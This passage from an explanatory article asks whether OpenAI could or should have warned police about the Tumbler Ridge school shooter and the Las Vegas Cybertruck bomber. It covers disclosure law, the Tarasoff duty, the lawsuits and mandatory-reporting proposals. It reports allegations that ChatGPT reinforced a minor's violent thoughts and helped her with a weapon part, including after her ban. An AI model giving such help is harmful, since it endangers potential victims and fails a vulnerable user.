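Zadig of Yahoo, which isn't a chatbot company, told the Times that he and others on his team have law enforcement backgrounds and know the signals that make a threat credible. He also thinks a company that learns of a threat is ethically obliged to act, even if the user turns out not to have meant it, because "we're not in the position to determine what's happening behind the keyboard". In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers had doubts about whether Van Rootselaar was serious. By Zadig's reasoning, those doubts would have been a reason to let the police find out.

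## Could a warning have stopped either attack?

A warning from OpenAI could have stopped an attack only if the company saw the danger, identified the user and reached a police force that could act, and if the police had both legal grounds and enough time. In Las Vegas, OpenAI would probably not have seen the danger, and Matthew Livelsberger left only five days for the remaining steps. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI saw the danger eight months before the shooting. It is hard to say what the police would have done with a warning, partly because that depends on guns whose history is still in dispute.

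### Las Vegas: five days

Livelsberger's questions probably wouldn't lead to a referral even under OpenAI's current criteria. But suppose a reviewer had read them on the evening of Friday 27 December and decided to call the police anyway.

OpenAI might have been able to identify Livelsberger fairly easily. Its investigator later found the account by looking for him, so the account must have contained something that led to him, perhaps a name or an email address. Deciding which police force to warn would have been harder. He lived in Colorado and was still writing about a target in Arizona on 31 December, so nobody reading his chats four days earlier could have told the Las Vegas police to watch a hotel.

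If Colorado officers had visited Matthew Livelsberger, the Las Vegas bomber, at home on 28 December, they would have met a serving soldier with no known criminal record. Each of his purchases may have been legal. He could have said he was going camping and target shooting, and what he bought that week would have been consistent with that.

The best evidence against the Las Vegas bomber was the journal on his phone. Police would normally have needed a warrant to read it without his consent, and a few questions to ChatGPT about fireworks and purchase limits might not have persuaded a judge to issue one. Colorado law also lets police ask a judge to temporarily remove guns from someone who poses a significant risk, but they would have had the same weak evidence.

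A visit could still have helped. Livelsberger was days away from killing himself, and an officer or someone from his unit might have noticed that he was struggling. He might also have politely sent them away and left earlier than planned. On the published evidence, a warning probably wouldn't have stopped him, mainly because OpenAI had little in his questions to warn anyone about.

### Getting word to Tumbler Ridge

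OpenAI could probably have identified Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025. After the shooting, the RCMP asked a court to order the company to hand over the name, date of birth, phone number, email and billing information for her two accounts, according to CTV News' *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026). Even a few of those details would have given police a usable lead.

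She used several names, so a report from OpenAI under one surname might not have matched a police file under another. On the day of the attack, the officer in charge reported a suspect called Jesse Jacobs and a possible second shooter called Jesse Vanrootselaar. Police confirmed that they were the same person only after watching the school's camera footage, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). Even so, in such a small town, local officers who had been to her home would very likely have known whom OpenAI meant.

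Information was slow to reach those officers even after the shooting, when OpenAI had to ask the province for an RCMP contact. Constable Jonathan Paquin, who wrote the RCMP's applications to the court, said news of the two ChatGPT accounts came from the FBI on 15 February, five days after the attack. OpenAI may already have been talking to other RCMP officers by then. A delay of a few days would hardly have mattered in June 2025, though.

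A warning in June would have given the police eight months to act, but there was less to find that early. The messages in which she allegedly prepared the attack with someone else began in November 2025, five months after the ban, and in January she was still deciding between her old school and a mall. Officers who visited in June might have found no date, no chosen school and perhaps no real plan, so they could hardly have arrested her for plotting an attack. To prevent the shooting, they would have had to do something that summer with effects that lasted until February, such as getting her long-term treatment or removing the guns from the house.

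### What the police already knew

Police had come to the family's home repeatedly over several years because of her mental health. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald, who commands the RCMP in British Columbia, said officers had apprehended her more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. Some of those episodes ended in hospital. In 2023 she spent weeks in treatment in Prince George, and she later described a break from reality that October after taking psychedelic mushrooms. The last known police visit, about her mental health and self-harm, was in spring 2025, shortly before OpenAI banned her.

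On one reading of this history, a call from OpenAI would have told the police little new. They knew she was unwell, and they had already taken guns from the house once. A report that she was writing violent scenarios for a chatbot might have led to another visit and assessment, after which she would have gone home.

The other reading is that the report would have told police something new and worse. The visits police have described were about her mental health, and the most recent was about harm to herself. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff were reading about violence against other people, reportedly including mass murder at a real mall. A doctor or officer who knew that might have asked different questions and kept her under closer watch. She was still 17, so police would also have had a reason to involve her mother.

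Police would have had legal options too. Canada's Criminal Code lets officers seize someone's guns without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the guns put that person or others in danger. A judge then reviews the seizure and can bar the person from having guns for up to five years. A judge can also order someone who lives with a barred person to store guns elsewhere.

Lawyers and firearms instructors told Global News that police may also take guns if an unlicensed member of the household can get into the safe. Van Rootselaar's own licence had expired in 2024. An officer who had OpenAI's report could have started by asking who knew how to open the safe.

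### The guns that police gave back

Officers seized guns from the home "a couple of years" before the shooting, and the lawful owner, whom police did not name, later got them back by petitioning a court. In the days after the attack, police did not say when the guns were returned. Global News described them as recently returned, and a relative told The Globe and Mail that they had come back about a month before the shooting.

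If the relative is right, the police still had those guns when OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, and kept them for about seven more months. Dan Jones, a retired Edmonton police officer who now runs a justice studies program, said an owner might get guns back after a mental-health case by showing that the person was on the right medication and that there had been no incidents for a couple of years. A new report to police about fantasies of mass killing would have made that much harder to argue.

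Jerry Steele, a Vancouver defence lawyer, said courts very rarely return guns in such cases, particularly when young people are involved. This owner got the guns back, so the judge may have heard a good argument that the public hasn't. Global News (2026) has learned of sealed court documents that could help explain what happened.

The guns may instead have been returned well before June 2025. CFJC Today's *Guns in photo posted by Tumbler Ridge shooter's mother were legal* (2026) describes a picture of a full gun cabinet that the shooter's mother posted on Facebook in August 2024. A retired RCMP weapons officer thought all the guns in it had been legal to own at the time. The guns pictured may not be the ones police seized, and the picture may have been older than the post. But if the seized guns were already back in the home by June 2025, a referral could have led to a second seizure. Rob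 Dhanu, a former federal prosecutor, said police can step in again if a safety concern continues.

It is also unclear whether she used one of the returned guns at the school. Three days after the attack, the B.C. RCMP said in its *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that the main weapon used at the school "has never been seized by the RCMP and its origin is ...".

The FBI's evidence suggests otherwise. In October the FBI filed a complaint, the sworn document that supports a criminal charge, against the alleged co-conspirator. The complaint includes chats in which Van Rootselaar allegedly planned to use a semi-automatic rifle that police had confiscated and returned, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026). It also includes a photo said to show her with a rifle on the day of the attack. In November,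 Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* reported a further allegation that she had used a gun the RCMP had returned.

The later version seems more likely. The RCMP made its statement while it was still tracing the weapons, and an early trace can easily be incomplete. But chats about which gun she meant to use don't prove which one she used, and no court has tested the allegation. The RCMP could settle the matter, but its commissioner wrote in September that information about the guns would stay private during the investigation, according to The Canadian Press' *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (2026).

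Keeping one rifle might not have prevented the attack. The RCMP found other guns at the home, including the shotgun it thinks she used there, which it said it had never seized. The alleged co-conspirator told officers that she had stolen guns and ammunition from the family safe and hidden them in her room, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026). A referral would have had the best chance of preventing the attack if it had led police to remove every gun from the house.

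### The person who allegedly knew

The alleged co-conspirator is James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington. According to the FBI's complaint, Bryant and Van Rootselaar met in 2023 on Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats. From November 2025 until the day of the shooting, they allegedly discussed her preparations in private messages on Discord.

On 6 January 2026 she allegedly asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall, and Bryant promised not to. The FBI says Bryant tried to talk her out of it but never called the police, and that minutes before the attack Bryant agreed to handle the livestream. Prosecutors allege that Bryant sent her money for the attack.

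Bryant pleaded not guilty on 22 October (Owen, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court*). A grand jury had indicted Bryant the week before. An indictment means only that there is probable cause to pursue the case (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant*), so the prosecution still has to prove its version of events at trial.

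If the messages are genuine, a call from Bryant in January would have been a far better warning than a call from OpenAI in June. Bryant could have given the police the shooter's name, likely target and intended weapon five weeks before the attack. That information would have given them strong grounds to search the house that day. OpenAI's reviewers had been looking for credible and imminent planning, and by January there was apparently plenty of it, though much of it was on another company's service.

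This complicates the families' claim that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting but doesn't refute it, since more than one party could have had a chance to stop the attack. The day before the shooting, Van Rootselaar allegedly told Bryant that she didn't want to go through with it unless she knew "for certain" that someone would broadcast it. If she meant that, the families' case is stronger, because she could still have backed out at the last moment, and regular contact with police or doctors might have been enough to disrupt her plan.

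A referral in June 2025 would therefore have had a reasonable chance of preventing the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The chance was higher if the police still held the guns that summer, and lower if officers would have treated the report as another mental-health call about someone they already knew.

### What happened after other referrals

OpenAI has publicized two of its referrals. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo after OpenAI tipped off the FBI. They accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, Rijo reported. The authorities released him on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

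If he was in custody for the 54 days before his release, police arrested him around 20 June. OpenAI's published total of referrals covers July to September, so it probably doesn't include this case, the company's most striking example.

The other case, in South Palm Beach, Florida, involves cyberstalking (repeated online harassment or threats). A referral can be very useful in such a case because the victim may already be suffering and the police can stop the stalker, but this is different from preventing a murder.

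Even the Brazilian arrest doesn't prove that OpenAI saved anyone's life. The farmer may have been about to kill his son, or he may have been a disturbed man who would have kept typing and never done it. If the messages were as reported, the police were right to arrest him rather than wait. But the arrest made it impossible to find out what he would have done, so the number of arrests can't be treated as the number of attacks prevented.

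The opposite mistake is just as easy to make with Tumbler Ridge. Because we know that Van Rootselaar carried out an attack, her June conversations now look like the first step toward the school shooting, even though many people who write such fantasies never hurt anyone.

What police found when they arrived would be better evidence. A referral is much more likely to have prevented violence if they found a loaded gun, a map of a school and a goodbye letter than if they found a teenager writing a horror story. OpenAI could also compare users who barely met its referral threshold with users who barely missed it, and ask police what became of each group. If the second group later committed far more violence, the referrals probably did some good. Attacks are so rare that the company might need many years of cases to see a difference, but threats and assaults are more common and could show one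 sooner.

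## What does the law allow and require?

No statute in the United States or Canada required OpenAI to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025, though privacy law in both countries probably allowed it. The people suing the company over Tumbler Ridge are therefore asking judges to recognize a duty that lawmakers have not enacted. The best-known precedent for such a duty is a California case about a therapist.

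### What US law lets a company tell the police

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from knowingly disclosing the messages' contents. It protects account details, such as a name or billing address, less strictly.

Under the act's emergency exception, a company may disclose contents "to a governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure "without delay". The exception covers both a referral and an answer to an emergency request. Disclosure is optional, so a company does not violate the act if it sees an emergency and does not report it.

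The danger can be to "any person", so the company doesn't need to know who the victim would be. It also doesn't have to be right, as long as its belief is honest. But the emergency has to be urgent. The act also defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. On a strict reading, OpenAI could have sent Van Rootselaar's conversations to the FBI but not straight to the RCMP. The conversations could still have reached the RCMP through the FBI. OpenAI went to the FBI about the Brazilian farmer, and the FBI told the RCMP about Van Rootselaar's accounts after the shooting, according to the RCMP's court filings.

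The exception would have been of little use in the Las Vegas case. A reviewer who read Matthew Livelsberger's questions on 27 December 2024 would have struggled to believe that anyone was in danger, let alone urgent danger. After the explosion, the only known attacker was dead. The exception might still have applied for a day or two if the police feared an accomplice. Otherwise, if the act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI would normally have needed a warrant or another exception before handing over the logs. The legal basis it used is not public.

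Van Rootselaar's case is a closer call. The employees who reportedly believed that she intended real violence could have sent her chats to the authorities in good faith. But the company officially concluded that it saw no credible and imminent planning, so it could hardly have declared an emergency.

OpenAI's referral threshold resembles the emergency exception, perhaps because its lawyers based the threshold on it. But the act also allows disclosure with the user's consent, which possibly gave the company another way to report. OpenAI could argue that people consent when they accept terms that let it share data for safety reasons. A judge might not accept that argument, but a family suing over a massacre would be entitled to ask whether the company considered it.

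### Does the act cover chatbots?

All of this assumes that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, which is doubtful. The act covers services that let people send or receive messages, and services that store or process data for customers. Unlike an email company, which carries messages to other people, OpenAI uses its own software to respond to what users write. OpenAI could therefore count as the recipient of those messages, and the act lets a recipient consent to disclosure.

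ChatGPT processes data for customers, but the act protects that data only if OpenAI holds it solely to provide storage or processing. OpenAI also trains its models on many people's chats unless they opt out, so it may not meet that condition.

OpenAI relied on the act when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chat logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found on 3 December 2026 that the company had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reported. The ruling doesn't establish that the act never covers chatbots, because OpenAI had the burden of proof and the judge was deciding only whether to seal some records. If other courts rule that the act doesn't cover chatbots, companies will be free to call the police on weaker evidence, and users will lose the act's protection against disclosure to anyone else.

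US law imposes one firm reporting duty on online services, for child sexual abuse material. A company that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The largest services face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report. The law does not require companies to search for the material.

This duty uses the same body of law's definition of a service provider, so the doubt about chatbots arguably affects it too. OpenAI still reports the material in very large numbers. No equivalent rule covers threats of violence, however explicit.

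### What Canadian law lets a company tell the police

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, normally requires a company to get consent before sharing someone's information. But a company may disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime, including one that someone is about to commit.

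A company may also share information with a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's "life, health or security". If the user is alive, the company must tell them in writing, without delay, that it has done so. Notifying Van Rootselaar might have been dangerous if the letter had arrived before the police did. The provision about crimes has no such requirement, so it would have been the better choice if OpenAI thought the evidence was strong enough.

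British Columbia has its own privacy law for businesses, with similar exceptions for investigations and for risks to health or safety. Lawyers could argue about which law governs a company in San Francisco with a user in Tumbler Ridge. The answer probably would not have mattered much, since both laws could permit a call to the police and neither requires one.

OpenAI has publicly attributed its silence in June 2025 to its own referral threshold, not to Canadian privacy law. It later invoked British Columbia's privacy law to keep the logs sealed. Corley called this a "vague reference" and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest, although the motions had been pending for more than a month.

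### Tarasoff v. Regents

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided that Poddar needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. Officers picked him up, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her family. Poddar later killed her, and her parents sued the university, the clinicians and the police.

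The law normally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. Someone who overhears a murder plot on a bus may have a moral duty to call the police, but usually can't be sued for failing to. The exception is when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the likely victim, as a hospital has with its patients. California's Supreme Court decided in 1976 that a therapist's relationship with a dangerous patient was enough to create a duty, even though the therapist had no relationship with the victim, Tarasoff.

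Under the court's rule, a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The court found that the police owed Tarasoff no such duty because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

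Most states adopted some version of the rule. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), 29 states require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 permit but don't require them to disclose threats, and four have no such rule. In California, a therapist now satisfies the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the potential victim and the police.

### Could the Tarasoff rule reach a chatbot company?

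Drexel law professor Anat Lior thinks courts could extend the duty to AI companies that learn a user is dangerous. Therapists have to break strict confidentiality when they report a patient. Lior argues that a duty to report would conflict less with chatbot companies' other obligations, because they owe their users much less confidentiality.

This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the lack of a legal barrier to disclosure makes reporting easier but isn't a reason to require it. Many people also tell ChatGPT things that they would tell a therapist, however the law treats the conversation. The argument is stronger when it relies on what OpenAI knew. Its software flagged Van Rootselaar's account and its staff read her chats, whereas a telephone company usually carries a call without knowing that it contains a threat.

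Lior proposes a fairly narrow duty that would apply once a company's systems have flagged something as potentially dangerous. A judge would ask whether the company had acted reasonably, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a defective product. Lior calls the Tumbler Ridge case "relatively straightforward" because it involved both a flag and human review.

The special relationship is the main difficulty. A therapist examines a patient, has training in mental illness and can sometimes arrange for the patient's confinement. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. Its employees will never notice most of them, and its strongest measure against any of them is a ban. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court whose rulings bind Corley's court considered the case of a man who died after buying drugs from someone he had met on a social networking site. The court held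 that the site's operator owed him no duty of care because it had only provided neutral tools for communication.

OpenAI can cite *Dyroff*, but the plaintiffs can reasonably answer that ChatGPT writes its own messages, while the social network in that case passed messages between people. If ChatGPT made Van Rootselaar more dangerous, as they allege, OpenAI was not a bystander, and they may not need to prove a special relationship. They could also argue that the company took on a duty when it began checking users for signs of violence. That theory usually requires proof that the checks made things worse or that somebody relied on them, and the people of Tumbler Ridge did not know that OpenAI was checking.

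It is also unclear whom OpenAI would have had to protect. Poddar's target was obvious, but Van Rootselaar reportedly discussed a mall in June and eight months later killed people at her home and a school. California's courts have been strict about whether a victim is identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a violent teenager who said he would kill a young child in his neighborhood, and he did so within a day. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim.

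Lior acknowledges this problem and notes that some courts have instead asked whether the harm was foreseeable. A duty to call the police would fit that test better than a duty to warn a victim, since the police can visit a potential attacker without knowing the names of the intended victims.

A badly written duty could also discourage companies from looking for threats. If OpenAI is liable only for what its staff have read, it could reduce its legal risk by reading less. Lior expects judges to reject deliberate blindness when companies already know that people have been hurt. That seems likely in an extreme case, but it would be hard to prove that a company had chosen a slightly less sensitive classifier for legal reasons. Lior also worries that a broad duty would push companies into watching everybody.

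The argument is strong enough to survive an early challenge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, mostly because of the human review. But it would require courts to extend *Tarasoff*, and the lack of an identifiable victim is as serious a problem as the lack of a therapist-patient relationship. It wouldn't apply to Livelsberger's case unless someone at OpenAI had read his questions, or should have, and had reason to see a threat in them.

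### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

| When | Who sued | Court | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10 March 2026 | Cia Edmonds, mother of the wounded 12-year-old Maya Gebala | Supreme Court of British Columbia | ChatGPT helped the shooter plan, and OpenAI failed to report her. |
| April 2026 | Seven injured victims or families of victims, including Gebala's | Federal court in San Francisco | Negligence, defective design, and aiding and abetting the shooting |
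| 2 September 2026 | Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal | The same | Similar claims, with new allegations about OpenAI's executives |
| Announced 21 September 2026 | The province of British Columbia | The same | Negligence in failing to alert police, and inadequate safety protections |

The earliest suit in the table alleges that ChatGPT gave the shooter "information, guidance and assistance" (Patriquin, *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*, 2026). The April complaints give more detail about how the chatbot worked. Gebala's complaint blames GPT-4o, alleging that Van Rootselaar used this model and that OpenAI built it to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" (quoted in NPR, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026).

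British Columbia's complaint focuses on OpenAI's failure to contact the police. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It also says OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while its protections were "inadequate and unenforced". Any money the province wins is supposed to support the town, including a new school.

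"Failure to warn" can mean two different things here. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the main complaint is that OpenAI didn't alert the police. In June 2026, Bond reported, Florida sued OpenAI for not warning users that its product could be dangerous. Florida's claim is a standard one in product law and doesn't depend on whether the company knew about any particular user.

### Where should the cases be heard?

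OpenAI reportedly argues that the cases should be dismissed because they belong in British Columbia. It says the witnesses and records are there, and that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The company argues that British Columbia's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating companies based in the state, Weichel reported. As of 5 December, no ruling on these motions had been reported.

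Money is a large part of this dispute. According to Unpublished's *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm says that Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and have never awarded more than C$1.5 million in punitive damages. The firm also says that the estates of the murdered children can't bring damages claims in British Columbia. These limits explain why Canadian families would sue in San Francisco, but they may not persuade the judge to keep the case there. The US Supreme Court held in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) that less favorable law abroad normally shouldn't carry much weight in that decision, unless the foreign remedy is so inadequate that it is no remedy at all.

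Under *Piper*, courts also give less deference to foreign plaintiffs who choose an American court. But OpenAI is objecting to a court in its own city, where it presumably made the decision being challenged. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, gave this as the reason for suing in California. British Columbia itself chose the American court, which also weakens the argument about the province's interests.

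OpenAI has argued for the opposite move in another case. Canadian news publishers are suing it in Ontario over copyright, and it wanted an American court to hear the case. It lost an appeal over the question in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). This does not prove bad faith, because the facts and legal tests differ, and companies and plaintiffs both ask for the court that suits them.

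Both sides had tried mediation. Premier David Eby said the 30 new suits were filed because OpenAI walked away from it, which he called "inexcusable" and "disgraceful" (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). His account of who ended the mediation deserves some caution, because he supports the plaintiffs and mediation is usually confidential.

If OpenAI succeeds in moving the litigation to Canada, the case would probably continue, because judges who send a case abroad usually make sure that the defendant will accept the foreign court's authority. But the move could change which law applies. *Tarasoff* does not bind Canadian judges, and Canada's Supreme Court has mostly permitted disclosure of such dangers rather than required it. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), it allowed a psychiatrist hired by a defense lawyer to reveal a client's plans because the danger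 to a group of potential victims was clear, serious and imminent.

### How strong are the claims?

Even if OpenAI owed a duty, the plaintiffs have to show that a referral would have made a difference. Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Conduct usually fails that test if the same harm would have happened anyway. Canadian courts generally require proof that the harm would probably not have occurred without the defendant's negligence.

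Showing a reasonable chance that police would have prevented the shooting may therefore not be enough in either country. The plaintiffs will need evidence of what officers would have done in the summer of 2025, especially about the guns. Most of that evidence is in British Columbia, which helps OpenAI's argument about where the case should be heard.

The design claim avoids this problem because it concerns what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar rather than what the police might have done. The plaintiffs must instead convince a court that software can be a defective product. Ayanian notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. Courts have sometimes held Amazon responsible for defective goods sold on its site, but those goods were physical, such as a laptop battery that exploded.

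The law is changing, however. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had killed himself proceed with product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, rejects the product theory. He told NPR that these suits are really attempts to regulate speech and that "what causes somebody to commit an atrocity is often not clear". His point about causation is good, given everything else in Van Rootselaar's life. His point about speech depends more on what was in the messages. A chatbot that discusses the history of school shootings is easier to defend than one that helps an angry teenager with a weapon part, as ChatGPT reportedly did.

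Judge Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental-health problems "a central issue in these cases" when she explained why she would not redact sexual material. Her order decided only what the public may read, not whether the claims are sound. The logs may help the design claim more than the negligence claim, because many of the worst reported replies came after the ban.

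The aiding and abetting claim looks the hardest to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because they knew that terrorists used their services and did too little to stop them. That case arose under a federal terrorism law, but the court drew on general principles that require conscious and culpable participation. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, which makes it hard to argue that the company wanted her to succeed. The plaintiffs might do better by pointing to ChatGPT's tailored help, though they would then have to explain why that help counts as participation by OpenAI.

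### Why the Las Vegas case is different

No one is publicly known to have sued OpenAI over the Cybertruck explosion. The most obvious reason is that the explosion did little harm to anyone but the bomber. Nevada generally gives people two years to sue over an injury, so most such claims will expire around 1 January 2027.

A plaintiff would have a weak case anyway. As far as is known, nobody read Livelsberger's questions before the explosion, so OpenAI apparently never decided whether to refer him to the police. The plaintiff would have to argue that the company had a duty to monitor conversations more closely, which is much broader than the duty Lior proposes.

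The design claim would also be weak. A lawyer could argue that ChatGPT should have refused to discuss explosives with someone who also wanted an anonymous phone, but would still have to connect the chatbot's answers to a particular injury. Investigators did not establish that those answers made the device work.

### Are there laws that require a report?

Several recent US laws are related to this subject but don't cover it. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police, within 24 hours. But the law doesn't address cases like Tumbler Ridge. It defines critical safety incidents as events such as the theft of a model, loss of control over a model, and catastrophes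 with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a single user planning a shooting wouldn't normally qualify.

California and New York also have laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a humanlike relationship with the user. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to crisis services. Neither law requires operators to report threats against other people to the police.

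In September 2026 Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, was still criticizing the United States for letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Bond quoted him as saying the country was not "anywhere close to a meaningful regulatory regime".

In 2021 the Canadian government proposed requiring online platforms to notify the RCMP when harmful content suggested an imminent risk of serious harm. It dropped the idea after heavy criticism and left it out of its later online harms bill, C-63, which died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The bill was mainly about social media, so it would probably not have covered a private conversation with ChatGPT.

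Since the shooting, the B.C. government (2026) has asked Canada's federal government for national rules for all AI companies, including "clear reporting thresholds" for serious safety concerns or credible risks.

The effect of any new law would depend heavily on its wording. If Canada had adopted its 2021 proposal and applied it to chatbots, OpenAI could still have justified not reporting Van Rootselaar's account by saying it saw no imminent risk, which is the explanation it gave. OpenAI would have found it much harder to rely on that explanation under a law that required companies to report credible threats, whether or not an attack was imminent.

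## Should companies have to report threats to the police?

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, thinks the law should make chatbot companies report suspicious users, much as banks report suspicious payments. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued against forced reporting in a newspaper column, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). Geist accepts that, in hindsight, telling the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar would have done more good than banning her. He and Marple disagree more about the other users whose conversations companies would pass on.

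### Reports like those from banks

A US bank must file a suspicious-activity report when it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. The report goes to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which keeps the reports in a database that investigators can search. The bank normally has 30 days to file, but must also phone the authorities immediately about urgent matters such as terrorist financing. It may not tell the customer about the report, and the customer can't sue it for filing.

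The bank reports what looks odd, whether or not it believes the customer is a criminal, and investigators who can see other evidence decide whether it matters. Marple, who now runs a nonprofit called Maiden Labs that studies AI risk, wants the same division of labor for chatbots, The Star reported.

Tumbler Ridge is good evidence for his view. OpenAI had the violent conversations, while the RCMP knew about the mental-health apprehensions and the guns it had seized, so each had only part of the information it needed to judge the danger. The police couldn't ask for conversations they didn't know about, so OpenAI had to contact them first.

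Marple also argues that a company may keep quiet because a report would expose embarrassing things its chatbot wrote. The reaction to the Mother Jones articles shows that such exposure can bring political pressure. Five days after the first article, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would take up AI safety that session, according to paNOW's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Most of ChatGPT's worst replies came after the ban, so they can't explain OpenAI's silence in June 2025. But a company that fears this kind of attention has a reason to decide that a borderline case isn't worth reporting. A legal duty to report would make that less likely if it also covered the chatbot's side of the conversation.

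The bank system produces too many reports. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. They risk huge penalties for reporting too little and almost none for reporting too much. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls, which probably encouraged other banks to report more.

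The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found in a 2018 survey that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of its members' reports. The group wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the figure probably understates how useful the reports are, but most still seem to produce no results.

Chatbot companies would have the same incentive to report when in doubt. The White Hatter, a Canadian company that teaches online safety, asks whether the authorities could handle the volume. It cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show possible signs of a mental-health emergency. Presumably most of these people threaten nobody, so the figure is a poor measure of threats. But if OpenAI reported just 1% of them each week, the police would receive about 290,000 reports a year, compared with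 roughly 800 referrals a year at its recent rate.

Mike German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told the Times that more reports might overwhelm the police. He said officers can do little with a report unless it arrives in time and gives them something to act on. Researchers at Stanford reported in 2024 that the volume of tips about child sexual abuse material had already overwhelmed officers, who struggled to pick out the ones that would lead them to a child in danger. Threats would be harder to sort, because a violent story, unlike an abuse image, usually isn't itself evidence of a crime.

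German's objection is weaker if the police search the reports instead of reading each one as it arrives. A relative of Van Rootselaar's said the family got its guns back about a month before the shooting. If so, someone preparing for the court hearing could have searched for her name and found a report from June. But many novelists and angry teenagers would also be in a police database without knowing it.

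### Would companies become agents of the state?

Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, thinks companies have an ethical obligation to act on threats, but he opposes a law requiring them to. He told the Times that companies acting on behalf of the police might become de facto government agents, and that their investigations might then count as unconstitutional searches.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read someone's private messages. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies. If OpenAI's staff read a user's chats to enforce the company's own rules and then call the police, the government hasn't searched anything, and prosecutors can generally use what the staff found.

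That changes if the company searches on the government's behalf. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railroads, even tests that federal rules authorized but didn't require, because the government had strongly encouraged them. If a law made OpenAI search everybody's conversations for threats, a judge might treat each search as the government's own. The judge could then throw out the evidence against someone who was planning a murder.

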